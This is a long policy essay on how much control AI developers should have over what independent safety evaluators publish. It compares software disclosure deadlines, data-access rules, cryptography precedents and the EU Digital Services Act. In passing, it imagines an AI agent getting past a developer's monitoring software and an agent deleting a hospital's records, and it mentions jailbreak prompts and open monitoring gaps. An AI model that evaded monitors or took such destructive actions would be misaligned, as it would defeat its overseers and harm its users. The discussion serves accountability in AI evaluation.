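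Under Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a vendor has 90 days to release a fix for a flaw that the team reports. If it meets that deadline, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix is released, so that users have time to install it. If there is no fix by day 90, the team publishes that day, unless the vendor asks for a grace period and will have a fix ready within another 14 days. The policy is still in use. In the team's online list, *Reporting Transparency*, flaws reported to Apple on 30 October 2026 have a deadline of 28 January 2027.

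Vendors usually meet the deadline. By July 2025 the team had set it for 2,131 flaws and had published only 95 before users could get a patch. Since February 2015, when the grace period became available, the figures are as follows:

| Outcome | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Patched within 90 days | 1,629 | 84.5% |
| Patched in the 14-day grace period | 238 | 12.4% |
| Published without a patch | 60 | 3.1% |
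| Total | 1,927 | 100% |

Google made exceptions in only ten of 2,103 cases. They include Spectre and Meltdown, design flaws in computer processors, which took 216 days.

These figures do not prove that the deadline made vendors faster. As evidence that it did, Project Zero cites one vendor that responded 40% faster over a seven-year period and another that doubled the frequency of its security updates. The team also acknowledges that some vendors put its reports ahead of others that came without a deadline, so part of the gain may have come from delaying other repairs. Still, Google's researchers had worked without a deadline for years, and their experience is a good reason to distrust a delay that lasts until the vendor says it is ready.

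### When a delay protects users

A delay protects users if publication would give attackers new information and someone is using the time to make a fix. Users are still exposed until the fix reaches them. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, describes a common problem in which one company has a fix ready but the companies that build its software into their own products have not passed it on.

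Publishing too early may be less dangerous than it seems. Project Zero argues that a typical report describes only one part of an attack, and that anyone skilled enough to complete the rest could probably have found another way in. It makes an exception for flaws that are easy to exploit. Prompts that get past an AI model's safeguards may also be exceptions, since anyone can copy and paste them. The case for withholding a working prompt until the developer has blocked it is therefore stronger than the case for withholding most software flaws.

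Delay does little good when attackers are already using a flaw, so Project Zero then cuts its 90-day deadline to seven days, with a three-day grace period. It also publishes immediately if the vendor replies that the report is wrong or that it will not fix the flaw. The same rule would be useful in AI, because a developer that rejects a finding has no repair to finish and should not be able to ask for repair time.

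Some safety findings contain nothing that an attacker could copy. In the invented example, keeping the 30% failure rate secret would not make the model safer. Customers would keep relying on the developer's figure of 2%, though they might add their own precautions if they knew about the 30%.

A developer can have time for repairs without delaying the whole paper. Since 2025, Project Zero has been testing a policy of announcing which product a flaw affects and when the deadline expires within a week of reporting the flaw, while keeping the technical details private. Researchers with weight access could likewise publish the 30% figure and their criticism of the risk report immediately, and hold back the prompts for up to 90 days. Readers would have to trust the figure at first but could check it once the prompts were published, which would be impossible if the developer had them removed permanently.

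The comparison with software is limited. Project Zero can study many products without the vendor's permission, and it belongs to one of the world's largest technology companies. Researchers who use a developer's private weights work under a contract and may need the developer's consent for their next study. They would need the deadline in writing before they started because they would have little power to impose it later.

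### What the delay costs

Even short reviews can add up to weeks. At one point, ONS clearance took close to 15 working days on average. Researchers who use some of the Department for Education's datasets must then send the department the cleared output ten working days before publication. Together, the two steps would take nearly five weeks, even if no one disputed the findings. Researchers told the Office for Statistics Regulation that reviews by data owners and secure services made it harder to produce timely analysis. Some said they now had to submit full reports, where they had once shared only the relevant sections.

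Having to give two days' notice may hardly affect an academic whose paper will spend months at a journal, although Stephen Gorard, a professor at Durham University, told Schools Week that academics often do not know the publication date 48 hours ahead. Two days matter much more during a political argument. Shortly before the 2016 rule, research groups had used the pupil database to respond quickly to the government's plans for new grammar schools, which select pupils by ability. Their analysis cast doubt on the claim that the schools would improve social mobility.

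AI developers replace their models much more often than governments replace their school policies. Developers do not follow a fixed timetable, so the next table uses assumed intervals between releases, along with an assumption that an outside team finishes its study 45 days after a model's release. It shows how long the model remains the developer's latest after the findings appear.

| Delay before publication | Successor after 90 days | Successor after 120 days | Successor after 180 days |
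|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 days left | 75 days left | 135 days left |
| 7 days | 38 days left | 68 days left | 128 days left |
| 30 days | 15 days left | 45 days left | 105 days left |
| 60 days | 15 days too late | 15 days left | 75 days left |
| 90 days | 45 days too late | 15 days too late | 45 days left |

A delay of one week, the notice that METR gave developers, uses up little of the useful time, however soon the developer releases a successor. A delay of 90 days uses up most of it, even when the developer waits six months. If the successor comes after three months, a delay of more than 45 days means that the public first hears about the problem when the developer can say that the model is out of date.

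A late finding still has some value. Customers may keep using the older model, and its successor may share its training methods and faults. Other researchers with access to the new model can repeat the test on it. The finding is also evidence of whether the developer's past safety claims were reliable, whichever model is for sale. But the delay removes the chance to influence decisions about the model while people are making them.

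Delaying publication does the most harm when researchers test a model before its release. If they find a serious problem and must wait 60 days to publish, the developer could release the model on day 20, leaving the public exposed to the risk for 40 days without the warning. A delay meant for repairs makes more sense if the developer also holds back the model, or if the researchers may publish as soon as the model is released.

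### Pressure without a veto

Critics of advance sight argue that a data holder can change a paper without a veto or a threat, because the researchers know that the holder will decide on their next application for data. The researchers may replace "fails" with "may sometimes fail", or move the worst result to an appendix.

The 2016 dispute shows why researchers might feel this pressure. Schools Week reported that anyone who ignored the notice rule was unlikely to get the data again. The penalty was for breaking the rule, not for criticising the department, but Gorard said, "I need this for my job." Others feared that the department would use the two days to prepare attacks on unwelcome research. Allyson Pollock, a professor of public health, recalled that the health department used to issue press releases whenever a negative analysis appeared, saying that the research was wrong or that its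 authors had misunderstood the issue. These fears and recollections do not show how often researchers changed their conclusions.

Defenders of advance sight can point out that abolishing it would not remove the pressure on researchers, since a data holder could still punish them after publication. But a draft lets the holder object in private, when changing a sentence is easy and nobody else has read the original.

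Readers who see only the final version of a paper also cannot tell whether the developer asked for a finding to be corrected or softened. If the developer in the invented example objected that the team had tested the model without its public filters, the team could add that fact and keep the 30%, which would make the paper more accurate. Or it could write that the model "may fail under some conditions", which would hide the size of the problem.

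A two-day review gives data holders enough time to prepare a statement but not to rerun an analysis, while a 90-day review allows a thorough check and a long negotiation over wording. Holders could avoid much of this trade-off by giving their advice earlier. If their experts explained the data during the analysis, as the Office for Statistics Regulation recommends, the holders could receive the finished paper a few days before publication, with enough time to write a reply but little time to bargain over the conclusions.

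## The case for letting AI developers withhold material

AI developers argue that some material should be kept out of a paper permanently, not just delayed. In its October 2026 statement on independent evaluators, Anthropic presents this as an exchange in which the company withholds some information from the public but gives evaluators deep access to it, and the evaluators publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks. The stated aim is to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own.

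Developers have several reasons for withholding material, and all of them can apply to a single incident. Suppose an evaluator reports that an AI agent got past a developer's monitoring software while working for a customer. The report might quote the instructions that led the agent to do this, which other people could copy. It might explain which training method produced the behaviour, which a competitor would like to know. It might also describe a gap in the monitoring that is still open, or name the customer. The developer could ask to remove all four details, but a good reason for removing the customer's name doesn't justify removing the training method.

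### What the companies asked for in negotiations

In October 2026, Reuters's sources said Anthropic and OpenAI worried that evaluators working inside the companies might take secrets to rivals. This was the fear the sources described most directly, and it concerned the evaluators themselves rather than their papers. The measures under discussion included having the developer's employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two developers at once.

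According to the sources cited in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), both companies were asking for strict control over publication until at least 5 October, weeks after they had publicly promised evaluators editorial freedom. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not describe all its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it has worked with before control their own methods, findings and publications, but that it keeps a right to review and approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, but that it usually removes secret details and lets evaluators say when the cuts were large. The account of the companies' demands comes from two anonymous people, though Anthropic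 confirmed that it can veto reports by new evaluators.

An evaluator's inexperience is a weak reason to give the developer a veto. A new evaluator may well misread a model's behaviour, and the developer's staff may be the only people who notice. But they can point out the mistake in a comment on the draft, and reply in public if the evaluator ignores them.

Control over publication also does little to address the fear of leaks to rivals. An evaluator who wanted to give a competitor a training method could do so in conversation and would be unlikely to publish it in a report. Observers and a ban on evaluators working for two developers address that fear more directly. Employees may speak less freely with a colleague listening, and an evaluator tied to one developer has more to lose by annoying it, but neither measure gives the developer control over the report's text.

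### Detail that would help someone cause harm

Developers have the strongest case for withholding a passage when someone could follow it as instructions to cause harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, advises balancing completeness against security in documents for outside assessors, particularly where details of a model's safeguards could help someone defeat them.

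A developer can often block a harmful prompt, after which there is less reason to keep it secret. But some weaknesses can't be fixed this way. If researchers find a cheap way to strip the safeguards from models whose weights anyone can download, the developer can't update the copies people already have. Delaying publication for a set period would only postpone the harm, so the developer has a reason to ask for permanent redaction. Cryptography offers two precedents.

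#### The voluntary review of the 1980s

In the 1970s, academics began to publish research on strong encryption. Until then, few people outside the US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, had worked on the subject. The agency's director, Bobby Inman, warned that some of this research could harm national security. The American Council on Education convened a Public Cryptography Study Group to look for a compromise. Most members were academics, and the NSA's general counsel also took part.

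In 1981 the group recommended that authors in universities and companies voluntarily send the NSA their cryptography papers before publication. The agency could ask them to change a passage, delay publication, or withhold the paper, and would explain its request as far as secrecy allowed. If an author objected, an advisory committee could give its opinion. Authors could still publish their papers unchanged.

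One member, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented. He thought restraints were unnecessary and would damage research. In 1978 the government had imposed a secrecy order on one of his inventions, then lifted it after protests.

Some researchers did send in their papers, but the scheme never became compulsory and gradually fell out of use. A request from the NSA could also achieve little once copies of a paper were in circulation. In 1989, for example, Xerox sent the agency a paper on new ciphers by its researcher Ralph Merkle, and the agency asked the company not to publish it. Xerox agreed, but the programmer and activist John Gilmore obtained a copy from an outside reader and posted it on the internet.

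This history gives AI developers only limited support. The NSA could advise authors but had no veto, and the papers did not report faults in its products. Even so, it had an interest in the outcome, because strong public encryption made its eavesdropping harder. Much of the internet's security now relies on ideas that academics published in those years. If the NSA had been able to block their publication, its caution would have greatly harmed the public.

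#### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

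OpenAI and Anthropic did not name the affected algorithms, and they will not publish their methods, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) adds that they are also withholding the exact dates of the discoveries. The companies did tell people how to protect themselves. The newer post-quantum standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, rest on different mathematics, and both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to them in the first half of 2027.

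According to The Rupture Brief, the NSA and two other US federal bodies warned the public three days before the companies did. They said that discoveries disclosed by American companies affected some cryptography in current use. A government can therefore warn people about a weakness without publishing the evidence for it.

A warning of this kind still leaves people unsure how much it affects them. The joint notice reported no immediate and widespread threat, but the Rupture Brief also describes a notice issued that day by the NSA alone, which called the discoveries "a significant threat". The companies' statement did not settle whether the mathematics behind bitcoin was affected. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets.

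Even in this extreme case, the companies disclosed that the weaknesses existed and withheld only a method. This supports redaction, and a delay while officials prepare, but not a veto over the whole finding. Disclosure also did the companies little harm, because the flaws were not in their models and finding them showed how capable those models were. A developer whose own model has failed a safety test has much more to gain from silence.

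For that reason, the developer should be able to ask for a dangerous passage to be removed immediately, but someone else should settle any dispute. A government agency with the right expertise is the obvious choice for disputes about weapons or cryptography. It may be too cautious, as the NSA sometimes was, but it has less reason to protect the developer's reputation.

Critics of permanent secrecy can quote the companies themselves, which wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs." If a laboratory elsewhere can find the same weakness, withholding the method keeps it from attackers only for a while, and meanwhile other researchers cannot work out what else the weakness affects. This is a good reason to put an expiry or review date on every redaction, including those that look permanent when the developer makes them, though it does not mean that the companies should have published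 an attack on encryption still in use.

### Trade secrets

Anthropic cites information about computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive material. A developer may run hundreds of costly experiments to find one training method that works, and a competitor who reads about that method can use it without repeating the failed experiments.

Anthropic protects its most valuable secrets by withholding them rather than relying on redaction. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report on the October statement, explains that the company keeps its models' architecture even from the METR team that otherwise has employee-like access. Evaluators, like bank examiners, also work with other companies and may accidentally disclose something. Anthropic considers architecture especially risky to leak and usually of little relevance to a risk assessment. When it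 is relevant, employees can share it with explicit internal approval.

Withholding material from an evaluator makes it safer for a developer to give up control over the report, because the evaluator cannot publish a secret it never learned. But it also lets the developer decide what is relevant, and an evaluator will struggle to argue that a detail of the architecture matters without knowing what the detail is.

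A developer can reasonably ask an evaluator to remove a passage that reveals a trade secret. It would need a veto over publication only if the cuts left nothing useful, and the evaluator could nearly always still report that a model failed a test. Training methods lose commercial value as developers replace their models, so withholding the passage until a set date would often protect the developer well enough.

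The developer knows best what a competitor could learn from a sentence, which is a reason to let it decide what to withhold, but it also benefits if an unfavourable report loses its evidence, which is a reason to have someone else decide. Courts deal with the same problem by letting a judge read a disputed document in private before ruling on it, and a neutral technical expert could do this for an evaluator's report. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes terms under which Anthropic agrees the categories of sensitive information in advance but decides for itself what falls within them.

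The scientific objection to withholding material is that other people must be able to repeat a test. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that perfect replication may be impossible where it would expose sensitive techniques or rely on a company's intellectual property. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, which hosts openly shared models, has pointed out that reproducing a test may require access to a model's weights.

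Developers can argue that they would show evaluators far less if evaluators had to publish everything they saw. This is true of some secrets, and it is probably the best practical argument for a redaction right. But outside evaluation is no longer purely a favour from developers. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company that has made such a pledge can less easily threaten to withdraw access altogether, although it can still bargain over how much access to give.

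### Secrecy as a brake on competitors

Developers also have a safety argument for keeping training methods secret. A method that makes AI research more efficient would help every developer that read about it build stronger models sooner, including less careful ones. If society needs time to prepare for those models, publishing the method could do harm even though nobody could use it directly as a weapon.

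Anthropic relied on this argument in November 2026, after METR assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

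*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's defence of the cuts. McCandlish conceded that they left outsiders less able to check METR's work, but argued that the details had commercial value and might help competitors speed up their research. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it.

The time gained by keeping a method secret depends largely on whether competitors would find it anyway. In a hypothetical example, a competitor is 12 months of work away from a dangerous capability, and the method would make its research 25% faster.

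| When the competitor learns the method | Time until it has the capability | Time gained by secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Today, from a published report | 12 ÷ 1.25 = 9.6 months | None |
| After six months, by its own research | 6 + (6 ÷ 1.25) = 10.8 months | 1.2 months |
| Never | 12 months | 2.4 months |

A few weeks could be valuable if governments or safety researchers used them well. But they also give the developer that keeps the secret a lead over its competitor, which it can use to win customers and staff and to justify a higher share price. Reuters describes the dispute over evaluators in the context of the companies' pursuit of trillion-dollar valuations in possible stock market listings. The safety argument may still be true, but a developer has a strong incentive to believe it whether or not it is.

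A more serious weakness in the argument is that secrecy slows everyone except the developer that has the method and keeps using it. If rapid progress is dangerous, the public most needs evidence about the company that is moving fastest, and the redactions remove that evidence. Secrecy makes the world safer only if the developer also slows down or uses its lead for safety work, and a redaction right does not require it to do either.

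The argument could also justify a developer in removing almost anything about how it builds its models. A list of failed experiments, the number of chips in a training run, or even the news that a large gain is possible could help a competitor decide what to try.

This argument can justify removing the working details of an efficiency method for a limited time, but it gives much less support for hiding the size of the speed-up. In this case, METR published its overall estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. The argument does not support a veto over conclusions about risk, because competitors cannot use those conclusions to train a model.

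The developer should not decide whether to withhold material, since its claim is about the world's safety and not its own property. A rival developer could not judge the claim either, because showing it the method would defeat the purpose of withholding it. That leaves a government body or an independent technical panel. Arrangements for one are still at an early stage. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that there were as yet no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support such evaluators.

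### Information that would weaken security

Security information concerns the protection of the developer's systems. It includes where the developer stores its model weights, which employees can access them and what its monitoring software misses. A thief could use this information to steal a model.

Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) described two incidents involving its own systems that year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave them paid access to public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its public-facing systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses.

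These incidents support strict rules on what evaluators may store and where. They have little bearing on what evaluators should publish, because cutting a paragraph from a report does not protect the notes on a server. But publishing a description of a gap that is still open in a developer's monitoring could guide an attacker. The description could also end up in the text used to train later models, which might learn from it what the monitors miss.

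Developers can fix most security gaps, so they should be able to delay publication of the details only until a set deadline. Permanent redaction makes sense for details that stay sensitive after any repair, such as the names of the people who can copy the weights. Neither kind of information calls for a veto. The developer's security staff should be able to withhold a detail immediately, because a mistaken release cannot be reversed. If the evaluator objects, an outside security specialist should decide whether the detail stays withheld.

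Secrecy about security is a problem because the companies with the weakest defences have the most to hide. Customers who trust a developer with their data have an interest in knowing whether it keeps fixing the same faults. In their joint statement on cryptography, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them." This applies equally to a developer's own defences. METR's account of its near misses is a useful example of disclosure because it told readers the type of attack and its severity without showing them how to break in.

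### Duties to customers and investors

Developers also hold information that belongs partly to other people. They promise customers confidentiality, and data protection law limits what anyone may publish about identifiable individuals. Advice from a company's lawyers is privileged, so courts cannot normally force the company to reveal it, but sharing it with outsiders can forfeit that protection. 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic keeps customer data and privileged material from METR's team for reasons like these.

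These duties justify narrow and usually permanent redactions. An evaluator can write "a hospital" instead of the hospital's name and still report that an agent deleted its records. Delaying publication would not help, because the hospital's claim to confidentiality doesn't expire after 90 days. Where the duty comes from a statute, an independent lawyer can check whether a passage would breach it.

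Contracts deserve more suspicion as a reason to withhold material, because the developer helped write them. It could promise its customers and suppliers never to disclose any incident, then cite the promise when an evaluator discovers one. A developer that relies on a contract should at least have to show the evaluator the clause. It could also ask the customer for permission, since the customer may want publication more than the developer does.

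Developers' duties to investors are a weaker reason to let them withhold material. A bad safety result can lower a company's value, and US securities law restricts what a company may say while it prepares to sell shares. Once listed, a company generally may not give important news to selected investors before everyone else. A developer could reasonably want to know when a report will appear so it can prepare its own announcement. But the securities rules govern what the company tells the market, and an independent evaluator does not speak for the company.

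Securities law also requires companies that sell shares to the public to disclose important risks. Investors may be entitled to know about a finding serious enough to move the share price, so suppressing it could itself create a legal problem for the developer. The developer's duties to investors therefore support a few days' notice before publication and a ban on evaluators trading in its shares. Anthropic already takes the view that evaluators should not hold equity in a company they evaluate.

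## The case for giving the data holder no say over publication

The strictest critics would not let the organisation under study restrict what researchers publish about it on any ground, and some would not even send it a draft. They argue that readers cannot trust a result that the organisation could have blocked, and that the possibility of an objection affects which questions researchers ask.

### What a veto does to favourable results

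A data holder's veto over publication makes favourable findings less convincing. Suppose a safety test reaches the right verdict 80% of the time, so one in five studies of an unsafe model wrongly clears it. Without a veto, a reader who initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe should be 80% confident that it is safe after reading one favourable study.

Now suppose the developer lets several teams run the test independently and can block their papers. It releases only one paper, which is favourable. The last column shows how confident the reader should be in that case.

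| Teams that ran the test | Chance that an unsafe model gets at least one favourable result | Justified confidence that the model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 3 | 49% | 67% |
| 5 | 67% | 60% |
| 10 | 89% | 53% |

If each of five teams independently has an 80% chance of correctly failing an unsafe model, the chance that all five do so is 0.8^5, or about 33%. In the other 67% of cases, the developer has at least one favourable paper to release. A safe model would almost always produce one too, so a favourable paper is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

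These figures are invented, and few developers let ten outside teams study one model. But a developer that can cut results from a paper has much the same choice when a single team runs ten tests. Readers should also discount papers from a developer that has a veto but never uses it, because they can't distinguish it from one that does, so an honest developer has a selfish reason to give up its veto.

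This argument does not apply to courtesy drafts, because the researchers still choose which results to publish. People who oppose even courtesy drafts argue that the data holder can pressure researchers in private.

### Which questions researchers ask

A veto can also prevent studies from starting. A researcher might have six months' access to a model's weights and time for one project. She could compare two ways of training the model to refuse harmful requests, which the developer would welcome, or she could check the failure rate given in the developer's risk report. If she thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the developer would block the second paper, the first project is the safer choice, especially if she needs publications to keep her job. If she chooses it for that reason, the developer never has to object, so there is no act of censorship for anyone to discover.

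King and Persily (2019), of Harvard and Stanford, describe a similar problem in *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships* among academics who work inside companies as consultants. They usually need the company's approval to publish, and how much this restricts them often depends on how close their research question is to the company's products. King and Persily think such approval creates severe conflicts of interest and selection bias.

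The veto's effect on which questions researchers ask is hard to measure, because nobody can count the papers they decided not to write. Abolishing the veto would not remove this effect entirely, since the holder would still control future access to the data.

### Why a verdict is not enough

An evaluator who is free to publish a conclusion may still be unable to show the evidence for it. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of that evidence as possible. She thinks the science of whether AI might escape human control is so young that developers make few claims precise enough to verify. An evaluator's verdict therefore depends on difficult judgements, and outside scientists should be able to make their own.

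She also expects published evidence to expose weak evaluators, which would make it harder for a developer to get away with hiring a friendly one. She wants developers to learn from one another's safety methods, and public reports are their main source because they can't easily share details in private, for social and legal reasons.

That last aim is hard to reconcile with developers' wish to keep methods from their rivals, which was Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's evidence on research speed. Both aims could be met only where someone can distinguish methods that make models safer from those that make them more capable, and many training methods may do both.

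Cotra does not hold the absolute position that data holders should have no say over publication. She accepts that evaluators have to deal with redactions for intellectual property, and says METR's report on the incident left out its prompts and code.

### King and Persily's two groups

King and Persily argue that to study a company well, researchers need to know everything relevant about it, including its internal policies, systems and business plans, and must be able to publish without its approval. Companies give this information to employees and consultants, who cannot publish freely, but not to outside academics, who can. Since companies will not give one person both the information and the freedom to publish, King and Persily divide them between two groups.

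One group, a commission of senior academics, signs confidentiality agreements, sees whatever it needs, and gives up the right to publish from what it sees. This solves the problem of missing context. For example, a fall in users' reports of abusive posts might mean only that the company had moved the "report" button. The commission can ask the company's staff about this, work out which questions researchers can answer with the data, and tell other researchers what they need to know without revealing trade secrets.

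The other group is independent academics, who compete for access to particular datasets. Peer reviewers assess their proposals and the commission makes the final choice, without the company's involvement. These academics don't need the company's approval to publish, and it has less to fear from their papers because they don't learn its wider secrets. This solves the problem of trust, because readers know that the company could not have stopped the publication of an unwelcome result.

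The commission has to speak publicly in one situation, when the company withholds information that it promised to provide. The commission must then say so, and it does not need the company's permission. Otherwise the public might think that people who had promised secrecy were silent because they approved.

#### What the company still controls

King and Persily developed the model for research on Facebook and elections, and founded Social Science One to run it. Eight charitable foundations provided the initial funding so that researchers would not depend on Facebook's money. *Gary King instrumental in developing new model for academic collaboration with industry*, from IQSS, the Harvard institute that King directed, describes a model in which the firm has no right to approve or even review papers. In the Facebook agreement, King and Persily gave up part of that by allowing the company to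 review papers for privacy, though not to approve them.

The company also has a lot of influence at the start, so it has less need to block publication later. It helps choose the heads of the commission and chooses the general topic. It can step in if a project would break the law, affect a court case, violate privacy, or compromise its proprietary information or competitive position. Facebook said the focus would be "entirely prospective" and would concern upcoming elections. Read literally, that ruled out the 2016 US presidential election and the Brexit referendum, the votes at the centre of the controversy.

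King and Persily defend this by comparing the company to a foundation or a government, which also funds only the topics it chooses. The comparison is weaker for AI safety because a developer may be the only source of a model's weights. If a foundation declines to fund research on one company's failures, other people can still do it.

The two groups could also struggle to combine what they know. In the invented example, the independent academics could publish the 30% failure rate. But if the developer got its own figure of 2% by training the model on similar questions, only the commission might know that, and it could not publish what it had seen.

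The commission could get around this by inviting proposals to test the model on new questions. If the model did much worse on them, readers would learn, without seeing any training data, that the 2% was unreliable. But that would take another round of proposals and reviews, and the developer might replace the model in the meantime.

### How EU law handles trade secrets

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online services, requires large companies to give researchers access to data, so researchers do not have to bargain for it. Article 40, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers vetted by a regulator can obtain data that these companies do not make public. Their research must concern risks to society, such as harm to elections or public health, or how well the company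 is reducing those risks.

The European Commission set out the procedure in a delegated act, a detailed regulation it adopted in July 2025. The national regulator in the country where the company has its EU base, called the Digital Services Coordinator, makes the main decisions.

1. The researcher applies. The coordinator has 80 working days to decide whether to send the company a formal request for the data, and can extend this if it gives reasons.
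2. The company has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue only that it does not have the data, or that sharing them would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, in particular trade secrets. It must also suggest another way to meet the request.
3. The coordinator decides within 15 days.
4. If the company disagrees, it has five working days to ask for mediation, which it must pay for. The coordinator can decline to take part. If it agrees, the mediation must begin within 20 working days of the request and last no more than 40. The company can also go to court.

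The company therefore makes its objection before the researchers have seen any data, and a public authority rules on it. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) requires the coordinator to consider whether the company has substantiated the weakness it alleges, how likely and severe the harm would be, and whether the conditions of access would prevent that harm. Mediation cannot bind the coordinator, whose decision stands if mediation fails.

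The explanatory text in the version published by the European Union adds that commercial considerations are a reason to change how researchers get the data, not an automatic ground for refusal. For example, researchers could be required to work in a secure computing system.

#### What the texts say about publication

EU law comes close to giving the data holder no say over publication. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act requires vetted researchers to promise to make their results public free of charge within a reasonable period, subject to the rights and interests of the people who use the service. That clause does not mention the company's trade secrets, and Article 40 does not give the company a right to read, delay or block a paper.

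Companies might still gain some control over publication. When the coordinator sets the conditions of access, it can take account of contract terms that the company and the researchers propose, including non-disclosure agreements. A company could try to use such an agreement to bring in prepublication review. This would need the coordinator's approval, and the coordinator must publish the conditions of access, so other researchers might notice the clause. The company may also run the secure system where researchers work. The act sets security standards for these systems but does not say who should check the results that researchers want to take out.

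It is too early to know whether this will matter. Researchers have been able to apply for non-public data since 29 October 2025, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025). Bruns's conference notes from September 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), report Katrin Weller saying that coordinators had not yet approved any application. Twelve days earlier, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) wrote in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that AlgorithmWatch was already using such access to study Google's AI summaries. The two accounts conflict, but under either one, very few researchers have got as far as a paper that a company might want to stop.

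#### ChatGPT and the limits of the law

The law will soon apply to an AI developer. The European Commission announced on 31 August 2026 that ChatGPT counts as a very large search engine, which gives OpenAI until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Vermeulen and Lemoine expect outside researchers to be able to request OpenAI's data as a result, but they say it is unsettled how far the duties extend to ordinary chat, which does not always involve a web search.

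Access to model weights would be harder to obtain. The delegated act's examples of data include users' engagement histories, content moderation records and results of tests on new features, but not model weights. A researcher would have to convince the coordinator that the weights were necessary for studying a risk to society. OpenAI would almost certainly object that the weights are trade secrets, and that objection would be unusually strong.

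### Refusing the contract

Where the law does not require access, researchers can still refuse to sign away their right to publish. King and Persily describe a traditional bargain in the natural sciences in which a company that supports a university laboratory may review papers before publication but has no right of approval over them.

A university can more easily insist that the data holder have no say over publication than a single researcher can. If one researcher turns down a contract that gives the data holder a veto, a colleague may accept it. A university can prevent this among its own staff by refusing all such contracts. Social Science One requires the researcher's university to be a party to the data agreement, which gives the university a chance to object.

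Even the Lambert contracts bar academics from publishing research that a company pays for in full. Refusing contracts also does little to help the evaluators now working inside AI developers, because many come from nonprofits or companies and have no university to refuse for them. Evaluators could agree on a common rule, but each would be tempted to break it to get better access.

#### The licence that banned reviews

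Courts sometimes strike down a publication veto, though not always on grounds that would help researchers. In the best-known example, Network Associates, which made McAfee antivirus software, put a notice on its discs and download page telling customers not to publish reviews or disclose performance test results without its consent.

In July 1999 an online magazine, Network World Fusion, compared six firewall products, including one from Network Associates. According to the decision in *The People of the State of New York v. Network Associates, Inc* (FindLaw), the magazine appears to have asked for permission, been refused, and published anyway. Network Associates' product did badly, and the company protested, quoting its notice. New York's attorney general investigated and took the company to court.

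Network Associates replied that it had never enforced the ban and that such bans were normal in the industry. FindLaw's *N.Y. Case Calls Software License Speech Restrictions Into Question* (2003) gives the usual argument for them, which is that reviewers who ask first will get the latest version and so write a more accurate review. But a company can offer reviewers the latest version without the power to silence them. Network Associates seems to have recognised this, because it told the court it had adopted new wording that only asked testers to check with the company that they had the right version.

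The court ruled against the company in January 2003 because the notice was deceptive. The company called the bans "rules and regulations" in the notice, but the licence agreement did not contain them and was, by its own terms, the whole contract. Customers could reasonably conclude that some outside law prohibited reviews. The court banned the notice and ordered the company to tell the attorney general at least 30 days before it restricted the publication of tests or reviews again. The court rejected the company's argument that this order would restrict free speech.

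The decision left open whether a clearly worded ban in the licence itself would have been valid, and the order allowed new restrictions after notice, so the case did not establish a general right to publish. An evaluator who negotiated and signed a contract with an AI developer would find it hard to claim deception. The 30-day notice may be the more useful precedent, since it let a public official see a restriction on criticism before it took effect.

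### If holders refuse access

The most obvious objection to giving data holders no say is that they will refuse researchers access to their data. King and Persily accept this objection for companies that share data voluntarily. They think demanding unrestricted rights would end data sharing, except for research that the company can approve before publication.

Supporters of the strict position can reply that when a developer refuses to admit evaluators, customers and regulators at least know they are relying on its word. If the developer admits evaluators but keeps a veto over publication, the arrangement looks like independent scrutiny whether or not it is. This is a good reason not to treat the evaluators' work as independent evidence, but a weaker reason for them not to do the work. They may still find a dangerous fault and persuade the developer to fix it, which protects users even if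 they never hear about it.

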